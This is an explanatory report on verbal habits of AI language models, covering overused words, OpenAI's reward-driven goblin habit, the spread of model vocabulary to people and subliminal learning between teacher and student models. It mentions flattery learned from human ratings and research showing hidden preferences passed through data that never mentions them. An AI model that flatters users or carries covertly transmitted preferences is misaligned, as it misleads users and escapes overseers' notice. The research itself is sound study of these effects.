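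Wu and colleagues list other such habits, including routine praise for a question, generic reassurance and repeated offers of further help. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The closest is an Anthropic audit that scored unprompted excessive praise, agreement and apology from 1 to 10, where lower is better, in about 4,000 automated investigations per model. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These scores do not show how often any phrase appears in ordinary conversations.

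### How habits change between versions

New versions of a model lose some overused patterns and gain others. Astra had about 3,700 in Druck's data, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the patterns found in either model, 45% occurred in both. Because the two totals were similar, this means about 60% of Astra's patterns were already present in Sol. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

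Claude's total has fallen with each version that Graphite tested, from 3,746 patterns in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. The total fell only 4% between the last two versions, but the mix of patterns changed more. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5.

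The word "load-bearing", which literally describes a wall that holds up a building, appeared more suddenly. Jadhav cites a user who counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7. One person's count is weak evidence for the exact figures, but many other users made the same complaint, and some still reported the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Some habits are much stranger. Several GPT-5 versions developed a fondness for goblins, an accident of their training.

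### Why losing the famous signs does not make prose human

Graphite also tracked 11 well-known signs of model text, including formulaic endings and words that people associate with AI. Astra uses these signs 29% less often than the human writers do, but its overall vocabulary differs more from the human writers' vocabulary than the older GPT-4.1's does.

Graphite compared how often each model and the human writers used every word, then combined the differences into a single score. A lower score means the model's word use was closer to the human writers'.

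| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of word use from human text | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose (human score: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Overused patterns | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Em dashes | near the human rate | far below it | 88% below it |

Astra's word use is 8% further from human text than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.101, while Opus 5.5 moved 19% closer to human text. Both companies' models have nearly stopped using em dashes.

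The famous signs barely affect the score because they make up a tiny part of any text. Suppose a model uses a word 20 times per million words where people use it once. The overuse ratio is 20, but the word adds only about 0.00002 to the total variation distance. If the share of "the" falls from 6% to 5% of all words, the distance rises by 0.01, about 500 times as much, and hardly any reader would notice. Counting single words also cannot detect overuse of a phrase such as "this matters", because both words are common on their own.

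Removing a habit can make a model's writing less like human writing. The people in Graphite's sample used em dashes, so a model that almost never uses them also writes differently from those people. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers test for well-known signs of AI writing and remove them. That would explain why those signs fade first, but the data do not show what developers did.

Mannered prose uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Claude Opus 5 graded articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave its own articles the highest score of the three models. Astra's score is the closest to the human score, although its word use is the least like human text. Neither measure shows whether readers would mistake an article for human work or whether the article is good.

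### Constructions that make text hard to read

Some writing habits make a text harder to understand. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. They collected casual conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, and added five smaller open models for comparison.

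| Construction | Example from a model | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" | Unusual word order |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Thing with a verb meant for living beings | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" | The subject does not fit the verb |
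| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches ..." | The reader must remember the subject until the verb arrives |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The next word is hard to predict |

*When Students Write with AI* (2026) has a more severe example of stacked nouns from a student's research paper, "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop". It is not an established term, so the reader has to guess how the three nouns relate, without any gain in precision.

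All nine recent models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs meant for living beings. The human baseline for both features was a set of high-scoring essays by American school students, and professional writers might also use rarer word pairs than students do. In conversation, most of the nine models also used longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". That comparison used film and television subtitles as the baseline, which are only a rough match for a chat about buying a home.

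Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each sentence with a reworded version that had roughly the same meaning, which they made by having a program translate the sentence into Japanese and back. If a construction is rarer in the reworded versions, the model had chosen it over a simpler alternative. Most of the difficult constructions were rarer, especially in conversation and coding.

Translation tends to simplify any text, so this result alone would not prove much. But that simplification cannot explain why the word-pair effects grew across versions of Olmo 3. They were small or absent in the base version, as in the Llama models, larger in the chat version, and larger again in the version trained to reason in writing, where they were as large as in the recent commercial models.

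Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was larger than the statistical uncertainty in only eight. This is consistent with its lower score for mannered prose.

Clark and colleagues suggest that training for mathematics and code rewards short, dense answers whether or not a person can read them easily. To test whether such pressure can change grammar, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with this reward signal:

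R = c × f − λn

Here c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if not, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 if not, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. "The book the professor wrote" is one token shorter than "the book that the professor wrote", so its score is 0.03 higher when λ is 0.03.

In every training run with any penalty, the model ended up leaving out "that" over 98% of the time, whereas people tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. Runs without the penalty showed no consistent preference. The preference for shorter forms also spread to phrases absent from the training data, such as "sure (that)", but to only one of four unrelated constructions.

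In those runs, the model could drift freely from its starting point, but developers often add a term that keeps a model close to its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that term, λ is the penalty per token, and the shorter form saves Δ tokens, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of the shorter form by exp(λΔ/β). With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a penalty of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.3 and a penalty of 0.1 by 12. In the experiment, the preference for short forms did rise more gradually with this term.

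The experiment used a small model on an artificial task, so it shows only that a length penalty can have this effect, not that the companies' training caused the constructions in their models.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates reading times from the properties of the text. Model text had longer and rarer words than human text, and a higher predicted reading time per word. Its words were also 6.5% easier to predict from the words before them, which should make reading faster. This seems to conflict with the rare word pairs that Clark and colleagues found, but they scored pairs and triples of neighbouring words, and a word that is unusual after the one or two before it can still be predictable from a longer passage.

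### Swearing

Models working on long tasks often write out reasoning that users seldom see, and some swear in it. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched the reasoning from 200,353 test runs by 102 models for swear words and found them in only 14 models. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2% of its runs, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in 4.8% and MiMo V2.6 Flash in 4.5%. The six models that wrote "fuck" all came out in mid-July 2026 or later.

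The swearing mostly occurs when a task is going badly. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves," said Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report. The lower success rate does not show that swearing makes a model fail, because hard tasks lead to longer runs, which give a swear word more chances to appear. The comparison also mixes models with very different success rates.

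A few runs can account for most of the swearing. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an earlier report on that model alone, found "fuck" in 50 of 2,655 runs. The word appeared 316 times, but 241 of those were in two runs. The share of runs with swearing is therefore a better measure than the number of swear words.

Frank suspects that newer models swear more because developers train them on harder tasks, where they reach more dead ends and reproduce the language people use when they get stuck and frustrated.

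### How models' words spread to people

People have started saying some of the words that models overuse. Yakura and colleagues examined podcasts because a speaker in an unscripted conversation cannot paste in a chatbot's text. They later extended their data to April 2026 and used a classifier to select 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation, totalling 737,083 hours.

An estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT combines other words whose frequency had followed the same course before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, though the education figure was less certain. In sports podcasts, use of the word declined slightly.

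Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, as the public came to associate the word with ChatGPT and OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o for free users. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word because it made them sound like a chatbot.

The effect extended beyond "delve". Yakura and colleagues ranked 3,535 words by how strongly the early GPT models preferred them. Of the 36 words in the top 1%, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. Some, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with start dates well before ChatGPT, they found no such rise.

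Podcasts cannot show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot or from other people, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each participant, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random.

During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of their spoken descriptions and the alternative in 17%. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked to choose directly between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

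People also adopt each other's words in conversation, and the effect here was of a similar size, so a chatbot may influence vocabulary no more than a person does. Its reach is greater, though, because millions of people use the same model and it overuses the same words in every conversation. The experiment tested memory over only a few minutes, so it cannot show how long the new words last. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's wording.

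## How does training give a model a verbal habit?

A model can pick up a verbal habit in post-training if a reward signal happens to favour a word, or if the example answers use that word too often. The best documented case is the GPT-5 models' frequent mentions of goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal used to train a single optional personality.

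### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the examination. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can still be rare after a rise of that size, and OpenAI did not find it especially alarming at the time.

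A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality has its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Nerdy's prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

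Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the relative rate was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses. If the model had picked up the word from an internet fashion, it should have been spread more evenly. But this difference does not show that training caused the habit, because a request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins.

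OpenAI therefore looked at the reinforcement learning stage. Its coding agent, Codex, helped compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

That percentage shows how consistent the preference was, but not how large. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward signal could have been responding to the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with another word and scoring the same answers again would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI describes no such test. Either way, answers with goblins earned more reward, so training would have made them more common.

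The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, both rates would have doubled, though the first would still be much higher.

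OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were relevant to the conversation.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop between two kinds of training:

1. A reward signal favours a playful style.
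2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in what the model writes during training.
4. Some of this text becomes example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model imitates the examples and becomes more likely to use the word.

A model that only imitated its examples would use the word as often as they do. The habit keeps growing only if each round of training favours the word again, for example through the reward signal or the selection of the most playful answers. If each round multiplied the rate by 1.5, the word would be about five times as common after four rounds (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

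The loop can also spread a habit beyond the setting where it began. If the examples in step 4 do not include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use the creature words as part of its ordinary style.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

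These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

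Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. The instruction, which The Decoder quotes in full, forbids talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to run Codex without it.

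### How strong the evidence is

The findings fit OpenAI's account well. The habit was most common where the reward applied, the reward favoured it, and a later model that kept the habit had the creature words in its training data. The fall after March also fits, but it only confirms what the 78-fold difference had already shown, that the Nerdy prompt increased mentions of goblins.

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else the same. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model did not mention goblins, researchers could not tell which change was responsible. The reward's role is therefore a well-supported inference. Experiments do show that a reward can create a verbal habit. When Clark and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on length, the word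 "that" almost disappeared from its relative clauses.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly tested how the habit spreads, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They told the small model Qwen3-4B to mention a goblin in every answer, collected its answers to thousands of ordinary requests, and fine-tuned models on them under different system prompts. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models mentioned goblins when the training used persona prompts, no system prompt, or one followed by the other.

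| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model under a persona prompt hardly affected its answers under other prompts. The same was true of a prompt consisting of the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the habit's rate was 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. The habit spread widely only if the model had already learned it without a system prompt.

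A personality's habits therefore do not automatically spread to everything else a model writes. This result makes the later steps of OpenAI's loop more important, since examples without the Nerdy prompt could have made the habit more likely to spread. It does not contradict OpenAI's finding that the two rates rose together, because reinforcement learning may work differently on a much larger model.

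Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on how closely a prompt resembles the model's default persona, the way it behaves without a system prompt. When they trained under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39.4% of Qwen3-4B's answers under other prompts and 50.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Adding a penalty for changing how the model behaves without a system prompt cut these figures to 4.5% and 6.1%, while the habit remained just as strong under the training prompt.

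Across four learned behaviours and 15 prompts, a behaviour tended to stay more confined to a prompt that was further from the default before training. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance only roughly predicts how confined a behaviour will be.

### Other proposed causes

The goblins came from an unusual personality, whereas words such as "delve" and "intricate" became common in ordinary answers. Researchers have proposed several other causes for such habits, and the evidence for them varies.

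| Proposed cause | What tests show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| The words are common in the original training text | They are much rarer in public text collections than in model output | That the companies' own training text is similar |
| Human raters prefer certain words | Raters slightly preferred texts with more of them | That this preference caused the overuse in released models |
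| Human raters prefer familiar wording | Ratings favour text that a base model finds likely | That this makes released models repeat themselves |
| Models imitate text written by other models | Fine-tuning on such text passes on a habit | How much this contributes to the habits of commercial models |
| Models acquire preferences from unrelated data | Number lists can pass on a preference for an animal | That verbal habits spread in this way |

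### Frequency in the original training text

The simplest explanation for a model's overuse of "delve" is that the word was common in its training text. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tested this explanation with 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused when it wrote abstracts. These words had also become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, for no obvious scientific reason.

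These words appeared far more often in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in older biomedical abstracts, other scientific abstracts, Wikipedia or a collection made up mostly of news. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not published its training data, but the unseen part of that data would have to be very different from these collections to explain the gap.

Another popular explanation is that "delve" is more common in the English of the people who rated answers for AI companies, for example in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no regional variety in the International Corpus of English in which the 21 words were especially common. But the corpus has only about a million words of text for most varieties, in which an uncommon word might appear only three times, so Juzek and Ward could easily have missed a moderate difference.

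They also compared two versions of Llama 2 with the same architecture: a base model and a chat model with fine-tuning and human feedback. They used each version to score how unexpected the text was in 10,000 human abstracts and in GPT-3.5's abstracts on the same papers. Higher scores mean more unexpected text.

| | Human abstracts | GPT-3.5 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
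| Llama 2, chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

The base model's surprise scores were about the same for both kinds of abstract, while the chat model's score was 16% lower for the GPT-3.5 abstracts. This suggests that the habit comes from post-training, where Jang and colleagues also found most of the damage to random choice. But the scores cover whole abstracts, so the difference may come from features other than the 21 words.

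### Word choice and human feedback

If the people who rate answers for preference training choose those with "intricate" slightly more often, the model may learn to use the word more.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for overused words by having the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue about 9,850 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used some words far more often than the base version.

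| Word | Base, per million words | Post-trained, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| "reliance" | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| "underscore" (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| "radar" | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact ratios are unreliable for the rarest words. The base model wrote about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences. "Radar" is probably on the list by accident, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on topic. Still, of the 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in its text than in the human originals.

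This comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, because the post-trained version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. The goblin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data now suggest that supervised fine-tuning can also contribute.

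They therefore tested raters directly. Their first experiment, in the 2024 study, was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed put off by "delve" in an opening sentence. For the second, they had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and discarded any that contained the best-known AI words. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the words the post-trained model favoured. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often recruit raters from the Global South.

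Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounted for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the share differed from zero, not from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

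The result for "nuanced" also fits this explanation poorly. Its use had increased the most, yet participants chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" had before.

If the slight preference is real, it could still have a large effect. Preference training commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, which links the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B to the difference between the two rewards:

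P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A probability of 52.4% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If β is again the strength of the term that keeps a model close to its original probabilities, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(0.096/β). The odds rise by a factor of 2.6 when β is 0.1 and by a factor of about 120 when β is 0.02.

These factors compare a whole text that has many favoured words with one that has few, and they assume that training reaches the optimum. The calculation shows that a preference too weak for any single rater to notice could produce a strong habit, but it does not show that this happened in a released model. Wu and colleagues, in their review of verbal tics, also consider the mechanism behind overused words unsettled.

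Human feedback is a more convincing explanation for flattery. Wu and colleagues cite a study of five older assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in which Sharma and others found that answers matching the user's stated view often received higher ratings. Training on those ratings could make a model less truthful.

### The preference for familiar wording

Raters might also prefer familiar wording in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and argue that it is a major reason post-trained models give such similar answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

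Their model splits the reward for an answer y to a request x into its real quality and a bonus for familiarity:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln p_base(y | x)

Here p_base is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, used as a measure of how typical the wording is. α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters do not care about familiarity. The formula omits a noise term.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so the bias is clearly above zero.

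The effect on the trained model follows from the same rule as before. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). The familiarity bonus contributes a factor of exp((α/β) ln p_base), which is p_base raised to the power α/β, so:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. In the earlier example of a model continuing "Time is a", if α equals β, then γ is 2 and the probability of "river" rises from 66.5% to 86.7%, as it does at a temperature of 0.5.

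The HelpSteer result is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but the measured bias may partly reflect a preference for better writing. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more predictable. The estimate also comes from average probabilities per token and a single rating scale, so putting it into the formula for γ would not give a reliable figure. The claim that typicality bias causes the sameness of released models is an inference from the formula.

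Variety does not always shrink at the stage the theory predicts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and others during DPO. Depending on the model and the task, answers can also be more varied than they should be.

Typicality also explains some quirks better than others. It can make a model's most likely choice even more dominant, which fits a model that keeps telling the same joke about coffee. It explains less well a word such as "nuanced", which the base version of Llama hardly ever used, and it cannot explain the goblins, because a creature metaphor is seldom the most predictable way to make a point.

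### Habits copied from other models

Developers often train models on text written by other models because it is cheaper than human writing. If that text contains a habit, the new model will probably learn it. In the goblin experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-4B wrote all the example answers. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different company, mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers.

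Every answer in that training set contained a goblin, so the experiment does not show how strongly a rarer habit would spread. Companies rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, so it is hard to estimate how many habits commercial models have acquired this way. Models may also pick up habits from ordinary web pages, many of which now contain model-written text.

### Subliminal learning

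A model can even acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal.
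2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student that trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

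Students of Qwen2.5-7B named several of the animals more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect was not reliable. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, students named their teacher's favourite less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

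No single number transmitted the preference for pandas. Qwen's lists often included numbers such as 123 and 678, but these were equally common with and without the preference. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of lists.

Subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition, called its rank, made a large difference. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers at rank 4, the same rate as without any training. The rate was 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256.

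Nief and colleagues also found that, at rank 32, removing the system prompt the student had seen during training cut the rate from 50% to 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, which led them to call it a fragile product of LoRA. However, LoRA is not necessary, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after full training of Pythia-160M, a much smaller base model.

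Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and the student must come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this on letter counting. A Qwen student gained up to 32.5 percentage points from its teacher's text, while a Nemotron student reached 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. Direct training raised Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly. They trained thousands of student models with various settings and counted those that were more likely to name the target animal than any control was.

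| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin therefore helps a great deal but isn't essential. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training so long that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. The conflict with *Beyond Owls* may be due to the models or the trait, since a skill could be harder to pass on than a liking for an animal.

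In these small models, students picked up much of the preference from how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, though OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token instead of from finished text. Developers increasingly use this probability-based method in post-training. With it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer but did not always stop it.

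These experiments tested stated preferences and skills, so they do not show that an overused word can spread through data that does not contain it. But they raise the possibility that some of the preference for creature words could survive OpenAI's filter. Removing every example that contains such a word stops a model from copying it directly, but the data may still include other answers by the model that wrote those examples, and these could pass on some of the preference.

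## How are quirks detected automatically?

Most automatic checks count patterns in a large sample of a model's output and compare the counts with an expected rate. A full check has seven steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings and any system prompt, and record the exact model version.
2. Collect many independent answers, each from a new conversation.
3. Choose a human baseline with a similar purpose and audience.
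4. Count words, phrases and sentence patterns in both collections, and note how many separate answers contain each one.
5. Rank the patterns by overuse ratio.
6. Drop patterns whose excess could easily be chance, allowing for the number of patterns tested.
7. Have a person read the list, with examples of each pattern in context.

The wording of test prompts matters because it can change how a model writes. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. The share of answers with "structured thinking" was 19 percentage points higher with that prompt.

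### The Antislop profiler

Paech and colleagues built a program that automates most of these steps for fiction. It has a model write 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts at a temperature of 1, then counts single words and phrases of two or three words. Before counting phrases, it removes very common words, so "heart hammered against her ribs" becomes "heart hammered ribs". The table shows some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b.

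| Pattern | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|
| "Elara" | 85,513 |
| "unsettlingly" | 3,833 |
| "shimmered" | 2,882 |
| "stammered" | 2,043 |
| "heart hammered ribs" | 1,192 |
| "voice trembling slightly" | 731 |
| "said voice devoid" | 693 |
| "felt profound sense" | 550 |

Paech and colleagues also compared 67 models by listing each one's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused three-word phrases. They included a pattern only if it appeared in stories from at least three different prompts, because otherwise an unusual name repeated 50 times in one story could top the list. "Flickered" was on the word lists of 98.5% of the models, and "voice barely whisper" was on the phrase lists of 68.7%.

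Some entries look like false alarms. "Containment" was on 77.6% of the word lists and "addendum" on 74.6%, though neither is an obvious storytelling habit. A few prompts about secret laboratories could produce this result, because the baseline for single words is a general list of word frequencies, not a collection of stories. A reviewer could check which prompts led to these words.

Paech and colleagues warn that suppressing everything on such a list could remove features of a dialect or a minority style, so they recommend that a person check any list before use. Each list also applies to only one kind of writing, because a model's habits in fiction differ from those in business reports.

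Counting fixed phrases cannot find a pattern such as "it's not X, it's Y", where most of the words change each time. Paech and colleagues wrote search expressions for this pattern by hand, with a long list of exceptions to avoid false matches. Some models used it 6.3 times as often as human writers. Hand-written expressions find only the wordings that somebody thought of, but Graphite's search for phrases with a gap can find new ones if the gap is short.

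### Why rare words get inflated ratios

If a phrase never occurs in the human baseline, its overuse ratio requires division by zero. A common solution, called smoothing, is to add a small number such as 0.5 to every count. If the model text contains m uses in M words and the human text h uses in H words, the smoothed ratio is:

ratio = ((m + 0.5) / M) / ((h + 0.5) / H)

The table gives examples for two collections of equal size.

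| Uses in model text | Uses in human text | Smoothed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 27 |
| 40 | 2 | 16.2 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 39.8 |
| 4,000 | 101 | 39.4 |

A single human use cuts the rare phrase's ratio from 81 to 27 but hardly affects the common one's. The rare phrase may therefore rank first or far down the list, depending on whether one person happened to write it. The ratio also depends on the added number. With 1 instead of 0.5, the ratio in the first row would be 41.

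One remedy is to rank patterns by the lower end of a confidence interval. For collections of equal size, an approximate 95% lower limit is:

lower limit = ratio × exp(−1.96 × √(1/(m + 0.5) + 1/(h + 0.5)))

This gives a score of about 5 for the phrase with 40 uses against 0, and about 33 for the one with 4,000 against 100. The more common phrase now ranks higher, which makes sense because the evidence for it is much stronger.

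Paech and colleagues instead rank patterns that are absent from the human text separately. For a list of 2,000 patterns to suppress, their program takes 1,520 that occur in the human text and 480 that do not. This prevents patterns with infinite ratios from filling the list, though how many to take from each group is a matter of judgement.

### Allowing for many comparisons

A check that tests thousands of words at once will flag some as overused by chance. If a model used 10,000 words exactly as often as people do, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 500 of them.

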